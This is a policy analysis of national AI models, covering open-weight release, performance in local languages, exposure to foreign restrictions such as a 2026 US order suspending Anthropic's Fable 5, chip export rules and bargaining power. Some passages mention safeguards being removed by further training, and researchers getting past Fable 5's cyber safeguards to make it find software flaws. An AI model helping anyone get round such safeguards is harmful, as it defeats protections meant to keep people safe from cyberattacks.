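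### Whether to give the weights away

Critics of open releases mainly object that foreign companies can use taxpayer-funded models for free, and that nobody can take the weights back if a model turns out to be dangerous.

The first objection is weaker than it sounds, because a foreign company can copy Apertus without taking anything away from Switzerland. American and Chinese developers already have better models, so they would gain little from the weights, though they might find the filters and multilingual data useful. Swiss companies can use the model freely, which is part of what the public paid for.

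Releasing a model openly can cost a government money if it owns part of the developer. India is taking shares in Sarvam and Soket, and those shares could be worth less if any rival can host their models. It may also be unwise to publish a model trained on confidential material. If Noetra persuades Japanese manufacturers to share their factory data, the manufacturers will not want competitors to extract it from a model anyone can download. Training with the goldfish loss would reduce that risk but not remove it, as the 22 famous passages show.

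A stronger objection is that a release is permanent, and the Swiss team already faces a mild form of this problem. When someone asks the team to delete personal data, it updates its filters and includes the change in the next release of the weights. It advises users to download new weights every six months, but cannot make them delete the old ones.

Safety training doesn't solve this either. Hernández-Cano and colleagues point out that anyone with the weights can train the model further and remove its refusals. They tried instead to keep harmful material out of the training data, and left it to those who deploy the model to block attempts to trick it. Their filters remove personal details and the most toxic 5 percent of documents in nine languages, but were not designed to remove technical knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

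Publishing today's national models adds little danger. The Swiss team tested Apertus by hand on weapons, medical disinformation and other risks, and found nothing serious enough to delay its release. The larger version did give harmful answers to about 32 percent of the prompts in HarmBench, a standard safety test, compared with 39 percent for Llama 3.3 and 11 percent for Qwen 2.5. But harmful answers from a weak model are often not much use, and someone who wanted help with an attack could already download Kimi K3, which is well ahead of the best national models on the Artificial Analysis index.

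Propaganda in small languages is a partial exception. Hernández-Cano and colleagues warn that a very multilingual model could help people run influence campaigns in languages that other models handle badly. A national model might be the best available in its own language even if its general ability is far behind, so a low index score gives little reassurance about this risk.

The comparison with Kimi K3 also holds only while other developers keep publishing stronger models, and Meta and Alibaba are already becoming more closed. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models, a model from South Korea's Frontier AI programme could become the most capable one available to download, and its developers could no longer point to a stronger downloadable model.

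Governments should therefore avoid promising to publish a model's weights before they know what it can do. The EU has already made publication a condition of the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, although EUROPA is not due until 2027. A better rule would make release depend on tests of the finished model, particularly for help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. If the model failed the tests, the developer could still publish most of the training data, the code and a report of the method. Rebuilding the model would then take many millions of dollars of computing, which would stop most people who could misuse a free download.

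## Whether national models serve their own languages better

Supporters of national models often argue that foreign developers neglect smaller languages. Pak-Sun Ting, whose Hong Kong company Votee AI sells a model that works in Cantonese, says "the whole AI revolution is in English and Mandarin" (Gordon, 2026, *‘Sovereign AI’ is really about having a choice*). Badral Sanlig told Catherine Thorbecke, for a 2025 column in the Taipei Times, that he founded Mongolia's Egune AI because foreign chatbots handled Mongolian poorly.

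The opposing view is that developers now train the largest models on so much text, in so many languages, that a small local model can't match them even in its own language. Recent tests mostly support this view on knowledge and reasoning. National models have a better record at writing the local variety of a language, and a few come close to far larger open models on local culture.

### Why a model can be weak in a language

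A language can have many speakers and still offer developers little text. Cantonese and Korean have around 80 million speakers each and Indonesian more than 200 million, but Gordon notes that none of them has a body of text like that of English or Mandarin. *AMALIA Technical Report* (Simplício, Vinagre and colleagues, 2026) describes how the developers of Portugal's national model, Amália, started with 195 terabytes of the country's web archive and kept 5.8 billion tokens after removing Brazilian sites, duplicates and poor text. The Swiss team trained Apertus on about 2,600 times as many tokens.

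Text in other languages can fill some of the gap. AI Singapore included no dedicated Filipino text in the continued pre-training of *SEA-LION-v4.8*, so it attributes any improvement in Filipino to what the models learned from other languages and to their better general multilingual skills. Related languages can also mislead a model. *DeepSEA* (Han, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), a test of 12 Southeast Asian languages, found models misreading mathematics problems in Ilocano, a Philippine language. The word *lawas* means "week" in Ilocano but "body" in Cebuano, so some models began reasoning about health.

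The tokenizer affects cost. Han and colleagues found that GPT-5's tokenizer produces almost seven times as many tokens for Lao as for the same text in English, while Gemini 3 Pro's produces 2.3 times as many. Suppose a health ministry has 1,000 leaflets, each 1,000 tokens long in English, and pays $10 per million tokens to process them:

- **English:** 1 million tokens, or $10.
- **Lao, at Gemini 3 Pro's ratio:** 2.3 million tokens, or $23.
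- **Lao, at GPT-5's ratio:** almost 7 million tokens, or nearly $70.

A context window of 128,000 tokens would hold 128 of the English leaflets but only about 18 of the Lao ones at GPT-5's ratio.

A regional model doesn't necessarily avoid this problem. SEA-LION v4.8 kept Nvidia's tokenizer, so a billion training tokens of Khmer contain only about a fifth as much text as they would have with AI Singapore's earlier tokenizer.

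Developers who rely on tests translated from English can also miss a model's weakness in the local variety of a language. Google's Gemma 3 12B beats Amália by 8 points on a translated science test. Simplício and colleagues also asked both models to fill a gap in 70 Portuguese sentences with one of two words, such as *comboios* and *trem*, the European and Brazilian words for trains and train. Gemma chose the European word 21 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the final version of Amália.

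### Results from four regions

*INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test, with more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages from local sources such as school exams, professional licensing exams and driving tests. Apertus 70B answered 38.5 percent correctly, where guessing would give 25 percent. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 79.7 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 77.5 percent.

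Romanou also worked on Apertus, so bias against it is unlikely. But the researchers tested the first version of Apertus and required answers in a set format. The 70-billion-parameter model scored only half a point more than the 8-billion one, so trouble following instructions may have hidden some of the larger model's knowledge. The result is also an average over 91 languages, 32 of them African, which makes it weak evidence of how well Apertus serves the Swiss.

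In Southeast Asia, Han and colleagues tested an earlier SEA-LION model, version 4 with 27 billion parameters. One of their tests used science questions from Indonesian school exams, professionally translated into the other languages. In the eight languages with the least text, such as Khmer and Javanese, SEA-LION scored 71.5 percent, the same as Gemma 3 27B, the model AI Singapore had adapted to make it. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 86.1 percent. Han and colleagues work at Google, but models from OpenAI and Anthropic also beat SEA-LION by more than 10 points on this test.

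These results are much less favorable than AI Singapore's own tests of version 4.8, in which adaptation added 14 points to the larger model. Different versions and tasks could explain the difference. Adaptation may also help more with conversation and following instructions than with school science.

*L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (Jain, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) has 3,471 questions based on Indian textbooks and exam guides. In English, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 86.9 percent correctly, Gemma 4 31B 62.2 percent and India's Sarvam 30B 48.7 percent. Gemini had an unfair advantage because the researchers used it to generate and check the questions. Gemma's lead over Sarvam is harder to dismiss, though Gemma may share some of Gemini's advantage because Google makes both models. Gemma also outscored Sarvam in every Indian language in which the two were compared.

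Sarvam's larger model doesn't reverse the result. *VakyArth* (2026) tests whether models understand implied meaning in Indian languages, including Hindi and Tamil. On the multiple-choice questions, Gemma 4 31B scored 0.86 out of 1 and Sarvam 105B scored 0.77. Gemma also translated better.

Some evidence favors Sarvam. In *Inspect India Evals* (2026), Sarvam-M, an older model, scored 60 percent on Indian culture, while general-purpose models scored 10 to 30 percent. However, the models it was compared with include Qwen 2.5 32B and DeepSeek-R1 14B, which are old and fairly small. The reported scores are also all multiples of ten, so the test may have had very few questions. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) finds that Indian developers mostly report their own results on different tests. They could make comparison easier by agreeing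 on a common test.

The best result for a local model comes from Poland. *Evaluating Polish linguistic and cultural competency in large language models* (2025) introduced a test of 600 handwritten questions on history, geography, traditions, art, grammar and vocabulary. According to *Bielik 11B v3* (2026), the Polish model Bielik scored 71.8 percent, slightly more than a version of DeepSeek-V3 with about 60 times as many parameters. Bielik did not beat every open model, since the *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) had listed another DeepSeek model at 76 percent. But it came close to that score and needs far less hardware, which matters to an office that has to run the model itself.

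| Test | Questions | Local model | Best open general model | Best proprietary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local exams, 91 languages | Over 220,000 | Apertus 70B: 38.5% | Gemma 4 31B: 67.3% | Gemini 3.5 Flash: 79.7% |
| School science, 8 Southeast Asian languages | 5,880 | SEA-LION v4 27B: 71.5% | Gemma 3 27B: 71.5% | Gemini 3.7 Flash: 86.1% |
| Facts about India, in English | 3,471 | Sarvam 30B: 48.7% | Gemma 4 31B: 62.2% | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 86.9% |
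| Polish language and culture | 600 | Bielik 11B v3: 71.8% | A DeepSeek model: 76.0% | About 80% in early 2025 |

A government working with documents that can't leave the country should compare its local model with Gemma, which it can also run on its own computers, rather than with Gemini.

### Knowing the language and knowing the country

A model can write perfect Spanish and still give a user in Bolivia the speed limit for Mexico. To separate language skill from local knowledge, Romanou and colleagues sort their questions into four types and ask each question in both the original language and English. Mathematics questions have the same answers everywhere, so they mainly test language skill. Questions about laws and official rules have answers that depend on the country. A third type covers local facts that are well documented in English, such as major historical events, and a fourth covers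 those that appear mostly in local sources, such as folk practices.

Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 86.4 percent on the well-documented facts and 75.2 percent on the obscure ones, while Apertus 70B scored 45.1 and 32.2 percent. The proprietary models lose accuracy on local knowledge, as supporters of national models would expect, but they remain far ahead. On questions whose answers depend on the country, Gemini scored 77.7 percent and Apertus 39.5 percent.

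Gemini's score on the obscure facts fell by 12 points when it was asked in English, perhaps because it had learned them from local text. *The Masked Advantage* (2026), which covers roughly 80 models, similarly finds that models are generally more capable in English but that nearly all recall local culture better in the local language. The most capable foreign models were evidently trained on a lot of local text, whether or not their developers made local languages a priority.

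Sarvam does poorly on Indian law. Sarvam 30B correctly answered 31 percent of the legal questions from Jain and colleagues in English and 28 percent in Hindi, compared with 51 and 62 percent for Gemma 4 31B. Neither model's memory is reliable enough for a ministry to use for legal advice. Both would probably do much better if they could look up the current law, and where a model was trained would then matter less.

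Some knowledge is missing from every model. Romanou and colleagues found that the models they tested, as a group, did no better than chance on 13.6 percent of the questions about local facts, whether asked in English or the original language. Among countries with many questions, Ghana and Nigeria had the largest shares of these failures. A national programme could help by digitising textbooks and archives. If it published them, foreign developers could train on them too, which would be good for Ghanaians but would weaken the case for a separate Ghanaian model.

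### Amália

Portugal launched Amália on 1 July 2026, after 18 months of work. The prime minister, Luís Montenegro, described it as a way to reduce dependence on foreign, especially American, technology. The government plans to use it in education, defence, culture, health and public services (荀, 2026, *葡萄牙发布国家人工智能大模型“阿马利娅”*). Amália cost €5.5 million, and the state is adding €1.5 million for a second phase that runs until 2027 (Amado, 2026, *Governo lança Amália, modelo linguagem aberto de IA para "soberania digital"*).

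The developers wanted a model that treats European Portuguese as more than a minor variant of Brazilian Portuguese. They started from EuroLLM-9B and changed the last phase of its pre-training, adding the text from the web archive. That text made up only about 5 percent of the new mixture. The final training runs took about 26,000 chip-hours, roughly 1 percent of what SK Telecom used to pre-train A.X K1. These are the scores of the finished model and three others, out of 100:

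| Test | Amália | EuroLLM-9B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing European Portuguese when told to (200 conversations) | 95.9 | 70.5 | 88.3 | 18.9 |
| Portuguese linguistics (800 questions) | 43.6 | 38.5 | 51.1 | 49.8 |
| National school exams, multiple choice (about 1,800) | 68.4 | 55.2 | 81.3 | 82.8 |
| School exams in Portuguese, written answers (336) | 66.0 | 56.1 | 76.6 | 77.3 |

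Qwen got the best exam marks while writing mostly Brazilian Portuguese, so a model can do well on the exams without writing European Portuguese well. Amália improved on its base model on every measure, most of all in writing, and it would be a better choice than Qwen for writing a letter from a Portuguese ministry. Gemma is a stronger competitor because it writes European Portuguese almost as well as Amália and does better on the school curriculum. Simplício and colleagues used a larger Gemma model to write and translate some of Amália's training examples because they considered it the best open model for European Portuguese.

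The evaluation of Amália did not include any leading proprietary model. In September the government announced that Amália would be able to handle voice and images, partly to help staff who serve the public (RTP's *Modelo de IA Amália vai ter capacidades adicionais para ajudar no atendimento*, 2026). These staff also need correct answers, but correctness is Amália's weakest area.

### Translation in Ticino

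The Swiss canton of Ticino works in Italian and has to translate many confidential documents. Its staff may use DeepL, an online translator, but must sometimes remove personal details by hand first. The canton therefore hired a local company, Artificialy, to fine-tune Apertus 8B for a tool that runs in the canton's own data centre.

CNAS's claim that this tool beats Meta's Llama Scout rests on Artificialy's own tests, reported in EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino*. Apertus 8B scored 90 percent before fine-tuning and 94 percent afterwards, while Scout scored 91.4 percent. EPFL does not mention any fine-tuning of Scout. If fine-tuning had also raised Scout's score by four points, Scout would have scored 95.4 percent, higher than Apertus.

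The comparison is better evidence for fine-tuning than for Apertus. Still, a model with 8 billion parameters is cheap to run, and 94 percent may be enough for Ticino. The previous version of Artificialy's tool ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral. The canton switched to Apertus partly because its developers had published its training data, and officials felt obliged to use software they considered ethical. That is a legitimate reason to prefer Apertus, but it is unrelated to how well the model works in Italian.

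### Who uses them

Egune AI had about 20,000 daily users in 2025, when ChatGPT had around 700 million weekly users. Egune's daily users equaled roughly 0.6 percent of Mongolia's population of about 3.5 million, while ChatGPT's weekly users equaled 8 or 9 percent of the world's population. ChatGPT therefore had about 35,000 times as many users as Egune, but only about 15 times as many relative to population. Both gaps would be smaller if the ChatGPT figure were also daily. Thorbecke doesn't give the number of ChatGPT users in Mongolia, which would be the most useful comparison.

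Download counts are even harder to interpret. Apertus has been downloaded millions of times but has few known outside deployments. A developer's software may download the same model many times, and one download can serve a whole canton. Ticino planned to start with about 100 employees. For government tools like Ticino's, the number of staff still using the tool after six months would be more informative.

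Low use doesn't prove that a model is bad. Sanlig blames a shortage of money and chips, and ChatGPT had a long head start. People may also use a national model inside a public service without knowing it.

A ministry could run a fairly cheap trial to find out which model serves it best. It would collect several hundred recent, unpublished letters and questions in the local language and give them to the national model, the base model it came from, the best open model that runs on the same computers, and the best proprietary model. All four would be able to search the same laws and records. The ministry would have to replace confidential material with similar invented examples before sending anything to the proprietary model. Native speakers would then mark each answer separately for language and factual accuracy, without knowing which model wrote it.

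The ministry could compare the national model's marks with the base model's to see whether the adaptation was worth paying for, and with the other open model's to see whether it needs a national model for this work at all. It could then offer staff the two best models and track which one they keep using.

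## Whether a national model protects a country from being cut off

Many national programmes began with the fear that a foreign government or company could withdraw a model on which hospitals, ministries or armed forces depend. In June 2026 the American government forced the withdrawal of two models, though only for a few weeks. A national model can keep some services running if this happens, but its country usually still depends on foreign suppliers for chips and much else.

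### The restrictions of 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations that look for software flaws to fix.

Three days later, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone but kept its older models available.

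The order needed no new law. ChinaTalk describes it as a private "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can use to tell a company that particular exports need a licence. Officials acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Foreign users therefore lost Fable 5 but could still download a model that found the same flaws.

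The government lifted the order on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Some American organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, while foreign partners were still waiting when the order ended. A supplier can also make a model less useful without withdrawing it. Anthropic added a filter that blocks the reported technique but stops more harmless coding requests than before.

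Allied governments had little influence on this. Britain asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The EU had to negotiate with the White House because Anthropic could not restore access itself. The Next Web lists NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency among those that lost access, though the agency was still negotiating for access days earlier. Bertuzzi's *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026) quotes a European Commission spokesperson as saying that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners". At the G7 summit on 17 June, President Macron discussed giving "trusted partners" access to the best models, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models*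 (2026).

OpenAI delayed the public launch of GPT-5.6 after two White House offices asked it to release the model only to partners the government had approved. This was the first such request before a launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). About 20 partners got the model on 26 June. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected that such a process should not become the default, partly because it keeps the best tools from "global partners". The public launch followed on 9 July. A White House official denied that OpenAI had needed or received permission, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

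Kan and colleagues treat the delay of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as another case of this kind, but Washington did not order it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release in August because it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, and that it told the White House voluntarily. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, and foreign customers had to wait until then regardless of who had decided on the delay.

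European politicians called the June order a "kill switch". Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, argues that it was not deliberately aimed at Europe or any other ally. He is probably right, since Americans lost access too. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) suggests that the government may have wanted to cut off access to Fable 5 for everyone and used export controls because they were available. But good relations with Washington do not protect an ally from an order that isn't aimed at it.

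The order did little economic damage. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so probably few organisations depended on it, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do most of the same work. AI Frontiers adds that European governments had not yet built American models deeply into their administration or critical infrastructure. The more serious loss was in cybersecurity because, as the Brennan Center points out, banks, utilities and hospitals can use a model like Mythos 5 to find and repair weaknesses. No national model was good enough to replace it for this work. A national model could have kept routine services running, but the order barely disrupted them.

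The next restriction might last longer. The administration finished a framework for releasing frontier models in early August but has not published it, and the Center for American Progress considers it voluntary in name only. In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) noted that it was unclear whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

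### What stops and what continues

How much a country would lose if it were cut off depends on what it has of its own. The table covers the case where all foreign suppliers stop dealing with the country on the same day.

| What the country uses | What stops at once | What stops later | What continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign model over the internet | The service | – | Other models the country has installed |
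| A model stored in the country | Nothing | New versions, if the developer is foreign | The model, and any adaptation of it |
| Its own chips for running models | Deliveries and repairs | Some capacity, as chips fail | Every working chip |
| Chips for training the next model | New orders | Growth in the size of training runs | Training on chips already installed |
| A foreign cloud | Everything on it | – | Services with a working copy elsewhere |
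| Foreign software | Downloads and support | Security fixes | Installed copies and open-source tools |
| Data | Access to files a foreign company stores | New foreign collections | Copies in the country |

Holding a model's weights does the most to protect a country from being cut off. Just Security points out that anyone who has the weights can run the model without restrictions, which worries American officials but is what a dependent country wants. This is equally true of a national model, a downloaded Chinese one, and the Qwen components that led to Naver's elimination from South Korea's tournament.

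A model's weights are useless without computers to run them, and Chatham House finds that most countries' cloud computing depends almost entirely on American providers. A ministry that runs a national model on an American cloud could lose access to it as quickly as it could lose ChatGPT. To avoid this, the ministry needs a copy of the model on domestic computers and staff who know how to start it.

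A country would not need many chips to run an emergency service for its hospitals and ministries. At one byte per parameter, the weights of A.X K1 take up 519 gigabytes. One server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has about 1,120 gigabytes of memory, so it could hold the model and still have room for users' documents. Serving the whole population would take many more of these servers.

A downloaded foreign model would do this job as well as a national one of the same quality. Having trained a model from scratch helps later, if foreign developers stop publishing new ones, but the team still needs chips. Training from scratch therefore protects a country well if models become harder to get while chips remain available, as happened in June, but much less if chips become unavailable too.

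### South Korea without American suppliers

South Korea has done more than most countries to build its own models, so it is a good test of whether such models would protect a country if the United States stopped all exports of AI chips, software and services to it this month.

If the United States cut off South Korea, Korean companies would immediately lose Claude, ChatGPT and anything they run on American clouds. A.X K1 would keep running, because SK Telecom bought the chips itself and the model's Apache 2.0 licence is permanent. The official copy is on Hugging Face, an American website, but losing access to it would not matter if someone in South Korea had already downloaded the model. The many Korean workplaces that run Chinese open-weight models on their own computers would also be little affected.

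The three teams left in the national tournament could probably finish the models due in January, as long as their rented chips are in the country. They could then keep training at about the same scale. A team can improve its models for some time without more computing power, as SK Telecom did with A.X K2.

Frontier AI would suffer most, because the government would have no supplier for the 10,000 Vera Rubin chips it plans to buy. The $919 billion data-centre plan that South Korea announced in July would have the same problem. The plan is for 8.4 gigawatts of capacity by 2029, and SK Group and Naver have committed to filling 2.2 gigawatts with Nvidia's Rubin systems. Kan and colleagues write that the country can pay for land, power and buildings, but that spending more cannot guarantee it the newest chips. The Korean chip designers Rebellions and FuriosaAI could supply some replacements, most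 likely for running models, but they are behind Nvidia and AMD in software and in the number of chips deployed.

South Korea could also retaliate against an American chip embargo by withholding memory. Samsung and SK Hynix make much of the advanced memory that AI chips need, and SK Hynix's newest memory is meant for the same Vera Rubin systems that South Korea wants to buy. If deliveries stopped, Nvidia would have trouble supplying its American customers. South Korea would be reluctant to do this because it would hurt two of its own largest companies, but the threat makes an embargo unlikely. The threat didn't help Korean users of Fable 5, who lost access along with everyone else.

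### How common the dependence is

Most countries would be in a weaker position than South Korea. CNAS finds that Nvidia supplies the chips for 45 percent of the infrastructure projects in its index. More than three-fifths of infrastructure and model projects have a disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those have an American partner, so American companies take part in about half of all the projects.

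The true figures are probably higher, because some projects, such as the University of Cape Town's computing centre, have not disclosed what chips they will use. The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 percent between April and August, but such projects can still be unable to expand without a foreign supplier. For example, CNAS names only Korean organisations as partners in A.X K1, although SK Telecom trained it entirely on Nvidia chips.

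### American chip rules for other countries

Whether a country can buy these chips depends on American export rules, which have changed repeatedly. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided countries into three groups and let only a small set of close allies buy chips almost without restriction, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). AI Frontiers notes that the rule put western Europe and much of eastern Europe in different groups. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and replaced most of it on 19 November 2026.

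Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the new rule, which treats countries differently:

- **Close allies.** Exporters generally need no licence to send advanced chips to countries such as South Korea, Japan and the members of the EU.
- **Five countries with a high risk of smuggling.** Exporters now need a licence for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the customer is an American company that qualifies for an exemption.
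- **Countries that already needed licences.** The rule restores earlier requirements for several groups of countries, which include the Gulf states.

Exporters also need a licence to send chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The limit is 12 million points on the American government's scale of chip performance, or roughly 760 Nvidia H100s at about 15,800 points each. Even a close ally's data centre may therefore have to turn away a large Chinese customer to keep getting chips.

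In the five countries, the exemption for American companies makes it easier to rent from an American cloud than to own chips, although a rented service can stop overnight. Microsoft, for example, could qualify to bring chips into Malaysia without a licence, while the Malaysian government's supplier would have to apply for one.

The new rule also removes an export category for the weights of advanced AI models, but this gives foreign customers little protection. The government restricted Fable 5 more than a year after it stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, so it evidently did not need the category to restrict a model.

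### Whether a slower loss is better

CNAS argues that a national data centre "only shifts exposure from one layer of the U.S. tech stack to another". Brookings also considers full independence unrealistic. Both are right that the country remains dependent, but being cut off at the new layer would harm it much more slowly.

A country that runs its own model on imported chips avoids most of the harm from a short dispute. Under the June order, a hospital that relied on Fable 5 would have lost it within hours and gone 18 days without it. If Washington had instead stopped chip deliveries for 18 days, a new data centre might have opened a few weeks late, and patients would not have noticed.

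In a dispute that lasted for years, however, the country's models would fall behind and its chips would wear out. It would have to find other suppliers, and Chinese chipmakers can hardly meet demand at home. But it would at least have time to negotiate. Britain had no such time in June, and its role in testing AI models, including Fable 5's safeguards before launch, did not get it an exemption.

AI Frontiers proposes that European countries gain bargaining power by hosting data centres for American developers, which are short of computing power. Anthropic, for example, agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month to rent capacity from a competitor, xAI. But this would put pressure on the companies, not on the government, which issues the orders. Anthropic opposed the June order from the first evening and still had to obey it. Control over memory or chipmaking machines is probably more useful, because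 a shortage would affect the whole American industry.

The US government has a commercial reason to limit its restrictions. Brookings argues that the June order undermined the administration's plan to sell American AI around the world, since customers now have more reason to want alternatives. That makes long and frequent restrictions less likely, but officials who think a model is dangerous may care more about security than sales.

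A national model can slow the loss of services after a country is cut off from foreign models, but only if the government has prepared for it. If nobody has connected the national model to a hospital's records, it will not help that hospital on the day the foreign model stops. A ministry could test its preparations by turning off its foreign models for a day and seeing which services fail.

### Armed forces

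Military users have the most reason to want a model that nobody can withdraw. A foreign government is most likely to cut them off during a war it opposes, which is also when they need the model most. Disputes between a supplier and its own government add to the risk. In March 2026 the US Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026). An allied army that used Claude would have had no say in that dispute but would have had to follow it closely.

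An army can run a national model on a closed network for translation, maintenance records or summaries of reports, and accept that it isn't the best available. It could also run a downloaded Chinese model this way, but few American allies would trust one with military secrets, especially if they couldn't examine its training data. Defence is therefore one of the better arguments for having a national model rather than using a foreign one.

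Cyberwarfare is harder, because a model's usefulness depends on how it compares with the enemy's. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can, with the right tools, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A national model that is many months behind might translate orders well but still miss a flaw that an attacker's newer model finds.

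An army can reduce this problem by using the best foreign models while it has them. If engineers use one to find and repair a flaw in an air defence network, the repair remains after the supplier withdraws the model. The army would still need its own model for a war, along with spare chips to run it. A reserve of 800 chips, enough for 100 of the eight-chip servers that can hold A.X K1, would cost tens of millions of dollars, a small part of the $3.5 billion South Korea plans to spend on Frontier AI.

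## What the programmes change in international competition

A national model can be useful at home without affecting competition between the United States and China. Analysts disagree about whether the programmes together affect it. Some think they are too small to matter. Others hope they will produce a third group of suppliers, and still others suspect that they mostly create customers for American chips and Chinese models.

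### Whether the programmes are too small to matter

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes "scattered national projects measured in the low billions" as unlikely to change the strategic balance. Five American companies may spend more than $700 billion on capital investment in 2026 alone. Public funding for the EU's gigafactories, Noetra, South Korea's Frontier AI, Cohere and the IndiaAI Mission totals about 3 percent of that, and governments will spend most of it over several years.

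Dividing the money among countries also makes it less effective. Ten countries that each train a model like A.X K1 end up with ten similar models instead of one model with ten times the training.

South Korea has done well for its budget. According to its science ministry, Epoch AI's list of notable models from 2025 includes 59 from the United States, 35 from China and 8 from South Korea. But notable models are not necessarily close to the frontier.

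Even with a fairly weak model, a national programme could affect what a ministry pays for AI and whom it buys from. The argument from size is convincing about who will lead, but it matters less for a ministry's costs and choice of supplier.

### How a weaker model can lower the price

Suppose a health ministry would gain $100 million a year from using an American model. If it has no alternative, it should be willing to pay anything up to $100 million. Now suppose it also has a national model that would bring in $60 million of benefits and cost $10 million to run. The ministry can get $50 million without the American company, so it should refuse any price above $50 million:

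highest acceptable price = benefit of the foreign model − (benefit of the alternative − cost of running it)

The table applies this to other alternatives. It assumes that a free Chinese model would be worth $75 million to the ministry and would also cost $10 million to run.

| The ministry's alternative | Benefit after running costs | Highest price for the American model |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $100 million |
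| National model | $50 million | $50 million |
| Free Chinese model | $65 million | $35 million |
| National model, where small differences in quality are decisive | $5 million | $95 million |

The national model could therefore save the ministry up to $50 million a year even if nobody used it. But a ministry that would accept the Chinese model already has a stronger threat, so a national model gives it no further bargaining power. The benefit goes mainly to buyers who rule out Chinese models, such as defence ministries. Other buyers would benefit too if Chinese companies stopped publishing good models.

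The last row reflects an objection from the policy writer Anton Leicht, who argues in *Import Imperatives* that AI will make economic and strategic competition so tight that slightly inferior systems could leave a country's firms behind. In high-frequency trading, for example, companies invest heavily to gain microseconds. A trader with a slightly worse model might lose nearly every deal, so threatening to use one would give no leverage. But a ministry that answers letters from patients has no such competitors. A weaker model should therefore give public services more bargaining power than it gives exporters or armies.

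The savings would also be smaller in practice, because American developers compete with each other and can't charge each customer the most it would pay. A government with an alternative might do better to ask for longer notice before a suspension, or the right to audit the model, than for a lower price.

Governments can bargain with things other than models. Chatham House advises them to concentrate on one or two specialities and trade these for guaranteed long-term access to models or computing. It thinks energy may give middle powers the most leverage, because an energy shortage could be the main limit on AI by 2030. Replying to Leicht in *The Future's Not Set*, guywj proposes that allies pool their control over parts of the supply chain before they attempt a frontier model of their own.

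*AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies, warns that a country may be able to use such leverage only once before its customers find other suppliers. That is a good reason to offer a long-term exchange and avoid open threats. If South Korea withheld memory chips to get access to one model, American companies would immediately start looking for other suppliers.

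### Whether a third group of suppliers could emerge

Brookings thinks middle powers could become serious suppliers if they worked together, although it rates their separate projects poorly. It recommends that they supply AI for hospitals, power grids, railways and other critical systems, where customers may care more about who controls the technology than about its price. Competing on price in ordinary robotics looks hopeless, since China accounted for 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024.

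The programmes change international competition through public purchasing. EU public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on goods and services, so committing 1 percent of that to AI from participating countries would create €20 billion of annual demand, twice the public money planned for the gigafactories. A company with firm orders can borrow against them, and its early customers produce data it can use to improve the product. Airbus benefited from orders like this. Gaia-X, a European cloud project, had a standards association but little capital and no single organisation responsible for a product, and it never produced a rival to the American clouds.

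Trade rules limit how far governments can favour suppliers from particular countries. Brookings estimates that a credible joint effort would need several hundred billion dollars, while the most likely European and national funds can provide only tens of billions. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* puts the cost of an allied project to match the frontier higher, at about $500 billion, and treats it as a last resort if the United States restricts access and bargaining fails.

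Few countries are likely to supply language models to other governments. The ten largest investors in the CNAS index account for roughly 90 percent of disclosed investment, and governments outside the top ten rarely disclose more than a few hundred million dollars. The United Arab Emirates and Japan invest the most, but their large share of the total is weak evidence that they will sell language models to other governments, because the Emirates buy a great deal of American technology and Japan's Noetra is focusing on robots.

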